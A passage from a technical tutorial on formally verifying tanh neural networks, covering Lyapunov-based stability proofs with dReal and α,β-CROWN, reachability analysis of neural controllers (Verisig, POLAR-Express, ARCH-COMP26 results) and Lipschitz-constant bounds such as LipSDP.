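The oscillator approaches a closed loop from almost any starting point. When time is reversed, paths move away from the loop, and every path that starts inside it spirals into the origin. The origin's domain of attraction is therefore the inside of the loop, which extends slightly beyond ±2 in x₁.

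The Lyapunov network W has two inputs, two hidden layers of 30 tanh units and one output, with 1,051 parameters in total. Liu and colleagues trained it in PyTorch on 300,000 random states with x₁ between −2.5 and 2.5 and x₂ between −3.5 and 3.5. Training took about eight minutes on a 2020 laptop without a graphics processor.

The main query asks dReal for a state in this rectangle that satisfies both

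c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂

−x₂·∂W/∂x₁ + (x₁ − (1 − x₁²)·x₂)·∂W/∂x₂ > −ε

where ε is a small positive number. The left side of the second line is Ẇ. If dReal returns "unsat", W falls at a rate of at least ε everywhere in the band between the two levels. A path that starts in the band then reaches W ≤ c₁ within a time of (c₂ − c₁)/ε.

The highest level c₂ that Liu and colleagues could verify was 0.898, and the set W ≤ 0.898 covers 95.64% of the domain's area. Verification took 973 seconds. Levels close to 1 are hard to verify because the rate at which W falls in Zubov's equation contains the factor 1 − W, which is only about 0.1 when W = 0.898. The factor is even smaller nearer the domain's edge, where even a small training error can reverse the sign of Ẇ.

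The usual alternative to a network is a sum-of-squares polynomial, which an optimiser can find and prove valid at the same time. A degree-six polynomial covers 94.17% of the domain here, so the network gains little. On a stiffer version of the oscillator, the network covers 85.12% and the polynomial 70.88%. The gap is largest for a model of two electrical generators whose equations contain sines, which the polynomial method has to approximate with polynomials. The polynomial method covers 18.53% there, while a tanh network of the same size as before covers 82.52%.

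### The hole around the rest point

The query has to exclude the states with W below c₁. Since f(0) = 0, V̇ is exactly zero at the origin for any V, and dReal cannot decide a strict inequality where the two sides are equal. If V̇ is about −‖x‖² near the origin and δ is 0.001, every state within about 0.03 of the origin satisfies the relaxed condition for a violation.

A smaller δ shrinks this zone but never removes it, and neither does splitting the region into smaller boxes. The margin shrinks with the square of the distance from the origin, so even with linear bounds the boxes have to shrink in proportion to that distance. Each halving of the hole's radius adds roughly the same number of boxes, so no finite number of boxes can close the hole.

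A trained network usually also has real violations near the origin, because its minimum seldom falls exactly at x = 0 and so its gradient b there is small but nonzero. Close to the origin, V̇ is then approximately b·Ax, where A is the Jacobian of f at the origin. This changes sign with x, so V increases along trajectories on one side of the origin.

#### A separate proof for the middle

Near the origin, the system is almost linear, and linear systems have quadratic Lyapunov functions that one can calculate exactly. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, use this to fill the hole. They write f(x) = Ax + g(x), where g is the nonlinear remainder. For the Van der Pol oscillator, g(x) = (0, x₁²x₂). They then solve the matrix equation PA + AᵀP = −I, where I is the identity matrix, which gives

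V_P(x) = xᵀPx = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂²

V̇_P(x) = −(x₁² + x₂²) + x₁²x₂·(2x₂ − x₁)

The first term of V̇_P shrinks with the square of the distance from the origin and the second with the fourth power, so V_P must decrease along trajectories near the origin. But V̇_P is also zero at the origin, and dReal would fail on it for the same reason as before.

The solution is to divide out the tie. By the mean value theorem, the second term of V̇_P is at most ‖x‖² times the largest value of 2‖P·Dg‖ on the ellipse V_P ≤ c, where Dg is the matrix of slopes of g. If that value is below 1, the first term wins. For this system, the inequality to check is

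√5·|x₁|·√(x₁² + 4x₂²) ≤ 0.9999

At the origin the left side is 0, which leaves a margin of almost 1, so dReal can check the inequality on the whole ellipse, including the origin. Liu and colleagues verified it for c = 0.29. This agrees with a hand calculation, in which the left side reaches at most 0.973 on that ellipse and the inequality would hold up to c ≈ 0.298.

The test underestimates the region where V_P decreases, which extends to c ≈ 2.30, an ellipse with almost eight times the area. The smaller ellipse is still enough if a second query shows that every state in the rectangle with W(x) ≤ c₁ also has V_P(x) ≤ c, and if the set W(x) ≤ c₂ stays clear of the rectangle's edge. The network then guarantees that each path enters the ellipse, and V_P guarantees that it converges to the origin.

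Sometimes the quadratic function is enough, so it makes sense to try one before training a network. Many papers on provable regions of attraction use the same inverted pendulum, held upright by a controller that is linear in angle and speed. For this system, dReal proved the inequality for every state in less than a millisecond, so the pendulum model settles upright from any starting state. This result can also be checked by hand. The only nonlinear part is sin x₁ − x₁, whose slope lies between −2 and 0, so 2‖P·Dg‖ never exceeds 0.975.

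#### Other ways to treat the hole

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues exclude a set V ≤ c₁ from the verification, with c₁ just above the network's value at the rest point. They prove that every path from the larger set enters the excluded set and stays there. The excluded set makes up less than 0.1% of the verified region. The proof doesn't show that a path converges once inside, so the system might keep circling near the rest point, though that would be good enough for many machines.

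One can also build the first two Lyapunov conditions into the network. Yang and colleagues take the absolute difference between the network's output at x and at the rest point, and add a term that is positive everywhere except the rest point. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a tanh network in a formula that is positive for any choice of weights. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) multiplies a tanh network that grows with the square of the distance from the rest point by a second tanh network that corrects its shape. These designs put the lowest point exactly at the rest point, but V̇ is still zero there, so the tie remains.

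### dReal and α,β-CROWN on the same systems

α,β-CROWN needs one extension for continuous-time stability, because V̇ contains the network's gradient as well as its output. The extension adds the calculation of the gradient to the network's graph and bounds both together.

A verifier that takes only boxes as input also cannot use the set V(x) ≤ c₂ as its input region. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore moves the levels into the property. For every x in the box, at least one of these must hold:

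V̇(x) + κV(x) ≤ 0, or V(x) > c₂, or V(x) < c₁

The positive constant κ is the minimum rate at which V must decrease. A second property requires paths to point inwards wherever the set V ≤ c₂ touches the side of the box. The tutorial also describes an interface that accepts dReal's Python commands, so an existing dReal script needs only a different import line.

The 2025 paper gives run times for both solvers. Each system includes a neural controller with a tanh output and a Lyapunov network with a sigmoid output. The paper also gives new linear bounds for the slopes of both functions.

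| System | State dimensions | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Vehicle following a path, tight steering limit | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | no answer | 76,443 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | no result | 209,504 s, thin band only |

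In two dimensions, α,β-CROWN was about 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, partly because it uses a graphics processor. dReal's times also vary widely with the network. dReal took 39,265 seconds for the Van der Pol oscillator, compared with 973 seconds in the earlier example, which had no controller.

The conference paper by Liu and colleagues shows how much the shape of the network affects dReal. It does not name the activation function, but the longer paper on the same method uses tanh. The ranges cover three training methods on the same oscillator.

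| Hidden layers | Parameters | Verification time | Share of the domain verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 10 | 151 | 24–46 s | 85–87% |
| 2 layers of 30 | 1,051 | 538–3,207 s | 92–94% |
| 3 layers of 10 | 261 | 8,416–51,301 s | 93–96% |

A third hidden layer made verification much slower, even though the three-layer network has half as many hidden units as the one with two layers of 30. This is a good reason to prefer two hidden layers when using dReal for the proof. The training method also affected verification time. Among the networks with 30 units per layer, the slowest took six times as long to verify as the fastest.

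A barrier function proves that a system never enters an unsafe set, and it must satisfy conditions similar to those for a Lyapunov function. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* compared linear bounds with dReal on identically trained tanh networks. The linear bounds were substantially faster and could handle much larger networks.

Yang and colleagues prove stability in higher dimensions, but all their networks use leaky ReLU, a ReLU with a small slope for negative inputs. Their systems also move in discrete steps, so the verifier compares V at two successive states and doesn't need its gradient.

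| System | State dimensions | Lyapunov function | Controller's hidden units | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | network, 16 + 16 + 8 units | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 | 33 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | quadratic | 8 + 8 + 8 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | quadratic | 8 + 8 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with a distance sensor | 8 | quadratic | 8 + 8 | 8.9 hours |

In the systems with limited measurements, another network, with two layers of 8 units, estimates the state, and its errors add dimensions to the problem. All the proofs above two dimensions use a quadratic Lyapunov function, so their running times don't indicate how long it would take to verify a tanh Lyapunov network in six or eight dimensions.

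### Why each dimension costs so much

Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 100 boxes in two dimensions, 10,000 in four and a million in six. If the bounds are still too loose, halving the box width along every axis multiplies the count by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. With 100 intervals per axis, there are 10¹² boxes in six dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. A computer that handled a million boxes per second would need 12 days for six dimensions and three million years for ten.

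Verifiers do better than this because they split only where the bounds fail, but their run times still climb steeply with dimension. In the 2025 experiments, α,β-CROWN needed about four seconds in two dimensions and 21 hours in four. In six dimensions, it took 58 hours to prove only that the quadrotor's paths cannot leave a certain set. It checked a band of levels 0.00001 wide, which is not enough to show that the paths converge. For a quadrotor with 12 state dimensions, moving in three-dimensional space, the researchers instead simulated more than a million paths. All converged, but this does not prove that every path does.

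Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty in higher dimensions mainly to the products in ∇V·f. Both factors in each product are uncertain, and linear bounds on such products are loose.

A large system can sometimes be verified in parts if those parts influence each other only weakly. Liu and colleagues verified a network of ten Van der Pol oscillators, with 20 state dimensions in all, by giving each oscillator its own tanh network with three hidden layers of 10 units. With ten intervals per axis, ten separate two-dimensional problems have 1,000 boxes in total, while the joint problem has 10²⁰. Accounting for the links between the oscillators adds work, and dReal took 13 hours. An aircraft whose motions all affect each other cannot be divided this way.

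For a ten-dimensional system treated as a whole, they had to restrict the network to one hidden layer, and they verified a smaller region than the one obtained with a quadratic function. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* trains a larger tanh network for ten dimensions, with three hidden layers of 256 units, but describes verification in high dimensions as a remaining challenge for both dReal and α,β-CROWN.

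### What is proved and what is assumed

A completed proof shows that the model ẋ = f(x) settles from every starting state in the verified region. Applying this result to the real machine assumes that f describes it, including its masses, friction and delays.

The proof tolerates some error in the model. Suppose the machine's true rate of change differs from f(x) by at most η, and the gradient of W has norm at most L in the verified band. The error can then raise Ẇ by at most Lη, so W still falls if η is less than ε/L. Within the ellipse, a constant error such as a steady wind shifts the rest point, and the machine settles slightly off target. The query can also include a bounded disturbance as an extra input, but each such input adds another axis to split.

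Mistakes in setting up the problem can be harder to notice than errors in the physics. According to Li and colleagues, the published code for the 2019 method forces the controller's output to zero at the rest point. This is right for a pendulum, but a vehicle following a circular path leaves the circle if its steering is zero. The chosen point is then not a rest point, and the theorem does not apply. A check that leaves out the area around that point can easily miss this mistake.

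Yang and colleagues found a different fault in the code of another group, which had verified a six-dimensional aircraft model. The program was meant to skip only states in which all six state variables were below 0.1 in absolute value, but it skipped every state in which at least one was. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, the program skipped 47% of the box instead of the intended millionth. After the group corrected the code, it could no longer successfully train a network for this model.

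## A tanh controller in a loop

A neural network that controls a machine runs in a loop. It reads the state, computes a command and holds it for a fraction of a second before reading the state again. The property to prove is that, from any starting state in a given set, the machine reaches no unsafe state within a time limit. Some specifications also require the machine to reach a goal in that time.

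Control engineers call the machine being controlled the plant and describe it by a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the plant's state and u is the command. A reachability tool encloses all states the plant can pass through during a short time step, then starts the next step from the states enclosed at the end of the previous one. The chain of enclosures is called a flowpipe. If the flowpipe contains no unsafe states, the property holds. If it contains one, the tool usually returns "unknown", because the enclosures also include states that the plant never reaches.

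### How the enclosure grows

Each step carries forward the error from the step before, so errors compound. If an interval of width 0.1 grows by 10% a step, it is 0.26 wide after 10 steps, 0.67 after 20 and 1,378 after 100. The interval can grow like this even while the system is converging. If the true set of states also starts 0.1 wide but shrinks by 10% a step, it is 0.012 wide after 20 steps, and the computed interval is 55 times too wide.

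This can happen even in a very simple loop, such as

x_next = x − 0.5·tanh(x)

where the controller pushes the state towards zero. Let x start between 0 and 0.1, so that tanh(x) lies between 0 and 0.0997. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest state with the strongest push and the highest state with no push, which gives [−0.050, 0.1]. The true range is [0, 0.050]. The set of states has halved, but its enclosure has grown by half. As in the two-input network, interval arithmetic ignores the shared input, and a loop repeats this mistake at every step.

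The wrapping effect also causes growth. Suppose the plant only rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step. An axis-aligned box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long, and the next step rotates that larger box. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box has sides 16 times as long.

### Verisig: the network as a moving system

Flowpipe tools accept differential equations, not networks. Verisig, the tool by Ivanov and colleagues, therefore rewrites the network as differential equations. The formula for the slope of tanh, t′ = 1 − t², is already one. For a unit with pre-activation z, let

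g(s) = tanh(s·z)

where s is an artificial time that runs from 0 to 1. Then g starts at 0, changes at the rate z·(1 − g²) and ends at tanh(z). With z = 0.8, for example, g passes 0.380 at s = 0.5 and arrives at 0.664. The equation contains only a polynomial, which suits the reachability tool.

All units in a layer run in parallel. When s reaches 1, the system jumps to the next layer by computing that layer's pre-activations from the values reached and resetting s and every g to 0, and then runs again. A system that combines smooth motion with these jumps is called a hybrid system. With N units per hidden layer, this one needs 2N variables, a g and a pre-activation for each unit, plus a few for the clock and the output. The plant's state stays fixed while the network runs, then changes for one control period under the new command. The conversion is exact, so any error comes from the reachability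 tool, which was Flow\* in the experiments.

The first experiment was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gain enough speed for the opposite one. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid units and a tanh output. The property to prove was that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90, where the reward is 100 minus a penalty for engine use. Ivanov and colleagues had to split the starting interval, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 13 pieces because the network acts very differently from different positions. Verisig proved the property for 12 pieces, taking 8 to 24 minutes for each, and its upper bound on the number of control steps to the top ranged from 100 to 112. It failed on the piece from −0.6 to −0.59, and a run from −0.6 earned a reward of only 88. A controller with such a starting point can easily pass the usual test, which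 requires an average reward of 90 over 100 trials.

The second experiment used a tanh network with two hidden layers of 20 units to steer a quadrotor with six state variables. The quadrotor had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path for 30 control steps. Its starting positions formed a square with sides of 10 centimetres, cut into 16 smaller squares. Verisig proved that the quadrotor met this requirement from all 16 squares, in a total of 7.5 hours. The proof took a lot of computation because the network chose one of eight fixed commands at each step. Whenever an enclosure contained states that lead to different commands, the tool had to follow each possibility separately, and the number of branches can multiply from step to step.

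### Taylor models

Solving a differential equation for every unit is slow, so *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) instead approximated each unit by a Taylor series with a worst-case error bound. Later tools build on this idea by using Taylor models, each of which consists of a polynomial in the starting values of the state and an error interval called the remainder. The true value always differs from the polynomial's value by an amount within the remainder.

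In the simple loop, tanh(x) lies between x − x³/3 and x for positive x. For x between 0 and 0.1, this gives

tanh(x) ∈ x + [−0.00034, 0]

x_next ∈ 0.5x + [0, 0.00017]

The second range is [0, 0.0502], almost exactly the true range, because half of the x in the state cancels against the x in the command. One more step gives 0.25x + [0, 0.00011], and the enclosure now shrinks along with the true set.

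For each tanh unit, the tool computes an interval for the pre-activation, expands tanh around the interval's midpoint and bounds the error by Taylor's theorem. It then substitutes the incoming Taylor model into the polynomial. With a polynomial of degree two and a pre-activation within r of the midpoint, the error is at most r³/3. This bound is 0.0003 for r = 0.1 and 0.33 for r = 1. For r = 2 it is 2.7, which is worse than using only the fact that tanh stays between −1 and 1. Taylor models therefore work best when pre-activations vary little and the activation is smooth, unlike ReLU, which has no Taylor series at its kink.

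The remainder is still an interval, and it can grow like one. The product of p + I and q + J, for example, has the remainder

range(p)·J + range(q)·I + I·J

so a wide polynomial range magnifies even a small error. Once the remainder makes up most of the enclosure, a Taylor model is hardly better than an interval.

*Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) slows this growth in two ways. Preconditioning rotates the coordinates to fit the set before computing a range, which reduces the wrapping effect. Shrink wrapping replaces a Taylor model whose remainder has become too large with one that has no remainder. The new set is slightly larger at first but grows more slowly afterwards. On a model racing car steered by a tanh network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which takes 21 laser distance readings as input, Verisig 2.0 finished in 57 minutes, compared with more than 14 hours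 for its predecessor.

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) adds a choice between a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial for each unit. A Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of the function's values at evenly spaced points, so for tanh it stays between −1 and 1 however wide the interval is. The tool tries both polynomials and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after substitution. That one may not be closer to the curve, just as the closest lines did not give the best bound in the two-input network. The tool also carries remainders through the linear layers as matrices and turns them into intervals only when it has to, which avoids some of the wrapping.

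The table shows some of their results for tanh controllers. "2 × 20" means two hidden layers of 20 units, and the last column is a baseline in which α,β-CROWN passes Flow\* only an interval for the command.

| Task | State variables | Network | Control steps | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | α,β-CROWN and intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 2 | 2 × 20 | 60 | 4.0 s | 32 s | unknown |
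| Cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 | 50 | 2.8 s | 1,980 s | unknown |
| Quadrotor on a planned path | 6 | 2 × 20 | 30 | 13 s | 961 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 5 | 2 × 64 | 120 | 46 s | unknown | unknown |

The original Verisig took 1,837 seconds for a quadrotor starting set with the same limits, though on a different computer. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid units, POLAR-Express needed about nine minutes, while Verisig 2.0 spent five hours on the first control step and then failed.

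The baseline proved none of the properties in the comparison, although α,β-CROWN computes quite tight bounds for a network on its own. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the lost link between the command and the state. Linear functions can preserve this link, so a high-degree polynomial isn't required. CROWN-Reach, a newer tool built on the same bound propagation, passes on CROWN's linear functions instead of intervals and combines them with Taylor models of the plant. It proves many properties of this kind. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) also alternates between CROWN for the controller and Taylor models for the plant.

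### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verifying physical systems, has a category for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues published the results in July 2026 in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. The four tools that took part were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 12 benchmarks were cruise control, a cart steadied by a rotating weight (TORA), a car modelled as a unicycle, aircraft collision avoidance, a single pendulum, a double pendulum, an aeroplane, the attitude of a rigid body, a quadrotor, spacecraft docking, robot navigation and a pole on a cart.

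The report lists sigmoid or tanh units for five of them. The table shows results for the three tools that model the controller as specified, with each command held for a fixed period.

| Benchmark | Network | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, sigmoid | 3 × 20, tanh output | 4 | 10 | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.15 s |
| TORA, "tanh" | 3 × 20, tanh output | 4 | 10 | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.12 s |
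| Attitude | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 6 | 30 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Docking | 2 × 256 tanh | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 2 × 64 ReLU, tanh output | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 × 64 ReLU, tanh output | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |

The "tanh" controller for TORA has sigmoid hidden units according to the benchmark description and ReLU hidden units according to two of the tool sections, so docking is the only one of the five benchmarks whose hidden units are certainly tanh. The docking controller has three layers, and no tool proved the property for the full starting set.

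Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved safety condition, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054·distance

The starting set seems to be part of the problem. In its worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres away and moves at 0.396, while the speed limit there is 0.403, so an enclosure that grows by 2% in speed breaks the condition. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of both starting velocities, which lowers the worst speed to 0.198. The docking task that POLAR-Express solved was easier in this respect, with fixed starting velocities and positions within a square two metres wide. In CORA's run, however, the reachable set exploded over time although the simulated paths stayed stable, so the narrow margin does not fully explain the problem.

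CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had found that CORA's computed sets missed some simulated paths of a quadrotor of the same size, although a sound enclosure must contain every possible path. CROWN-Reach's independent proof is therefore useful support for the 2026 result.

immrax proved both TORA properties in 0.04 seconds each, but it assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously. This is a different system, and the answer can differ too. The other three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its specification, whereas immrax found that it fails under continuous control. For attitude control, immrax's results table reports a violation and its text reports a proof.

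At least one tool proved or refuted every case in ten of the benchmarks, though the collision avoidance benchmark was simplified to one fixed rule for the pilot's response. No tool settled docking or the cart-pole for their full starting sets. The outcomes hardly changed from 2025, though JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several tasks.

### What limits a proof

The difficulty of verification depends more on the number of control steps than on the time they cover. The cart-pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so its ten-second specification takes 500 steps. Only CORA proved the property, and only after each side of the starting set was reduced to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. Longer control periods don't remove the difficulty, because the plant then moves further between readings and the solutions to its equations become harder to enclose.

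A verifier can cover more steps by bounding several at once. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) distinguishes concrete reachability, which computes a separate enclosure at every step, from symbolic reachability, which puts several steps into one optimisation problem. This preserves the dependencies between steps, but the problem grows with each step added. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues uses concrete reachability, with a box or polytope after each step.

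A proof can also cover more steps if the starting set is smaller, but the number of proofs needed to cover the original set grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the example with 10% growth, keeping the width below 0.68 for 40 steps instead of 20 requires a starting interval about a seventh as wide. Covering the original set then takes seven proofs for one variable and 2,401 for four. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour on the quadrotor because it split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach, without splitting, proved the same property only for a starting set with sides a hundredth as long.

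Extra state variables make the polynomials longer as well. A polynomial of degree three has up to 10 terms in two variables, 84 in six and 455 in twelve, and the tool computes one for every unit in the network.

Wider networks take longer to verify and add more error. On Mountain Car, widening the two hidden layers from 16 to 200 sigmoid units raised Verisig 2.0's running time from 48 seconds to 21 minutes on 40 processor cores, and the remainders grew much faster. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues caution that the car also follows different paths under the wider network, so size may not be the only cause. Training on whole sets of states instead of single points made one of the competition's two navigation networks much easier to verify. CORA took 180 times as long on the other, which is the same size but had standard training.

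### After the last step

A reachability proof holds only up to its time limit. The quadrotor proof covers five seconds from a particular box of positions and velocities, so it does not rule out a crash in the sixth second. A Lyapunov function can prove convergence from every starting state in its region with no time limit, but someone has to find one first, and convergence alone does not guarantee that the machine avoids obstacles on the way.

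The two kinds of proof can be combined, provided they describe the same loop. If the enclosure at the last step lies inside a verified region of attraction, the machine avoids the unsafe states until then and settles afterwards. If the enclosure lies inside the original starting set, and the plant's equations and the specification don't change with time, the same proof applies again, so the guarantee has no time limit. The loops must match because, as the single pendulum shows, a result for a controller that acts continuously may not apply to one that keeps each command fixed for a twentieth of a second.

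## Proving things about the slope

Some requirements concern how fast the output changes. A credit score should never fall when income rises, a small sensor error should move a steering command only slightly, and a network that replaces a physical simulation should nearly satisfy a differential equation. Tanh has a derivative everywhere, so for a tanh network these are all statements about derivatives. By the chain rule, the derivatives of the three-layer network are the entries of

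J = W₃·D₂·W₂·D₁·W₁

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices containing the slopes 1 − tanh²(z) of the units in the two hidden layers. The weights are fixed, so only these slopes depend on the input, and each lies between 0 and 1. Any method that bounds pre-activations also bounds slopes, because tanh is steepest at zero and flattens steadily on both sides.

### Monotonicity, by hand

In the two-input network solved by hand earlier, let p₁ and p₂ be the slopes of the first hidden layer and q₁ and q₂ those of the second. Multiplying out the matrices gives

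∂y/∂x₁ = q₁p₁ + q₁p₂ + q₂p₂ − q₂p₁

with one term for each path from x₁ to y. If all four terms were positive, y would rise with x₁ whatever the slopes were. This is why a tanh network without negative weights is always monotone. Here one path has a negative sign, so the proof needs numbers.

The first pre-activations lie within ±0.8, so p₁ and p₂ are at least 0.559. Interval propagation bounded the second-layer pre-activations by ±1.328, which puts q₁ and q₂ between 0.245 and 1. The linear bounds of ±0.881 raise the lower limit to 0.500. The table shows the resulting lower bounds on ∂y/∂x₁ over the whole square, which also depend on the order in which the verifier multiplies the matrices.

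| How the verifier combines the slopes | Second layer within ±1.328 | Second layer within ±0.881 |
|---|---|---|
| Each path separately | −0.589 | −0.161 |
| From the output backwards: p₁(q₁ − q₂) + p₂(q₁ + q₂) | −0.481 | 0.060 |
| From the input forwards: q₁(p₁ + p₂) − q₂(p₁ − p₂) | −0.167 | 0.119 |
| Exact minimum over the four slope ranges | −0.059 | 0.339 |

With the interval bounds, every version of the proof fails. With the linear bounds, all but the crudest version prove that y rises with x₁. Swapping the two inputs only changes the sign of y, so the same bounds prove that y falls as x₂ rises. The true minimum of ∂y/∂x₁ is about 0.74, near the corner (0.4, −0.4). Even the method in the last row gives bounds well below this, because it lets the four slopes vary independently. The method is also impractical for larger networks. The expression is linear in each slope, so its minimum is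 at one of the 16 combinations of the slopes' end points, but a network with 200 units has 2²⁰⁰ combinations.

In VNN-LIB 2.0, monotonicity can be stated by comparing two copies of the network, but their outputs tie wherever the two inputs are equal, and splitting cannot resolve the tie. Proving that the derivative is positive avoids this problem and leaves a margin of 0.74. α,β-CROWN can check this condition, and Li and colleagues also apply it to the gradients in stability proofs. The derivative condition fails for some increasing functions, such as x³, which has zero slope at one point.

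### One number for sensitivity

A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The simplest way to find one is to multiply the norms of the weight matrices, since tanh never enlarges a difference. If we measure the size of a change by its largest coordinate in absolute value, the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. All three matrices in the example have norm 2, which gives L = 8.

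The true value is 4. For this distance, the sensitivity at a point is |∂y/∂x₁| + |∂y/∂x₂|, which for this network equals twice the larger of p₁|q₁ − q₂| and p₂(q₁ + q₂). Neither can exceed 2, and the second equals 2 at the origin, where every slope is 1. The product of norms is twice the true value because it is computed as if the worst signs occurred in every layer, whereas W₂·W₁ is twice the identity matrix.

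With Euclidean distance, each matrix has norm √2 and the product is 2.83, which is exactly right. Moving both inputs by ε covers a Euclidean distance of √2·ε, so the product also gives the correct limit of 4 for the first kind of distance. The Euclidean product is rarely this accurate for a trained network, because its weight matrices seldom stretch all directions equally.

#### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method called LipSDP that considers all layers at once. It compares two runs of the network. Let Δz be the difference between a unit's two pre-activations and Δh the difference between its two outputs. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so Δh has the same sign as Δz and is no larger, which means that

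Δh·(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0

LipSDP gives each unit j a weight λⱼ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest L such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² − Σⱼ λⱼΔhⱼ(Δzⱼ − Δhⱼ) ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and Δh. The sum is never negative for the real network, so this inequality implies ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖. Since Δz and Δy are linear in Δx and Δh, the left side is a quadratic expression. Such an expression is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the λⱼ that allow the smallest L under this condition is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

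For the narrow bump from the beginning, tanh(k(x − a) + 1) − tanh(k(x − a) − 1), the product of norms bounds the slope by 2k, LipSDP bounds it by k, and the true maximum is about 0.93k. LipSDP improves on the product because it accounts for both units rising together, which makes their slopes partly cancel in the subtraction. The remaining gap of about 0.07k arises because LipSDP compares two runs of the network, and subtracting one from the other removes the biases. Without them, the method cannot rule out one unit being at its steepest while the other is flat.

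The 2019 paper offered three variants: one with a single λ per layer, one with a λ per unit, and the most accurate, which also linked pairs of units. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) showed that the variant with pairs is wrong. For a network that approximates a cosine, that variant's condition holds for an arbitrarily small L, even though the network's steepest slope is about 1. The other two variants remain valid.

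They become slow for wide networks. With one hidden layer and one λ per unit, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for 500 units, 28 seconds for 1,000, 201 seconds for 2,000 and 735 seconds for 3,000, so doubling the width takes five to nine times as long. For deep networks, they split the network into pieces of five layers and multiplied the limits for the pieces. This took 12 minutes for 500 layers of 100 units, but it ignores cancellation between pieces. The digit network's 200 units are few enough for the original method.

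#### What replaced it

*ECLipsE* (2024) replaced the large program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows in proportion to depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extended this to limits that hold only within a chosen distance of a given input. Before each layer, the method uses the limit found so far to calculate how far each pre-activation can move, and narrows the range of slopes accordingly. For example, a tanh unit whose pre-activation stays between 2 and 3 has a slope between 0.01 and 0.07 instead of between 0 and 1.

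In deep networks, a local bound on the slope can be far tighter than the product of norms. For a 30-layer network with leaky ReLU units, the product of norms was 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the chosen input had norm 0.0015. No valid bound can be lower than that gradient norm, and the local bound fell almost to it as the region shrank. The fastest variant solves each step with a formula and takes almost no time, but its bounds are looser.

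*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP-based methods as generally much less scalable than the product of norms. Semidefinite stability tests for a whole control loop also scale poorly, because they grow with the total number of units. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop test to one whose size depends on the widths of the last two layers and not on depth. The reduced test still accounts for how the network and the machine it controls interact, which a single Lipschitz constant for the network leaves out.

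#### Why a global limit is usually too loose

A Lipschitz constant L for the network gives a quick robustness check. If the correct class leads by a margin m, no input change of Euclidean length below m/(√2·L) can alter the predicted class. The factor √2 appears because one score can fall while another rises.

In the two-input network, the sign of y gives the predicted class. At (0.4, −0.4) the output is 1.162, so L = 8 proves that the class stays the same if both inputs move by less than 0.145, and L = 4 raises this to 0.29. The class can't change until the inputs can move by 0.4, which is enough to make them equal. Even L = 4, the best global limit, falls more than a quarter short of that distance because it applies the sensitivity at the origin everywhere, while the sensitivity at (0.4, −0.4) is only 1.48.

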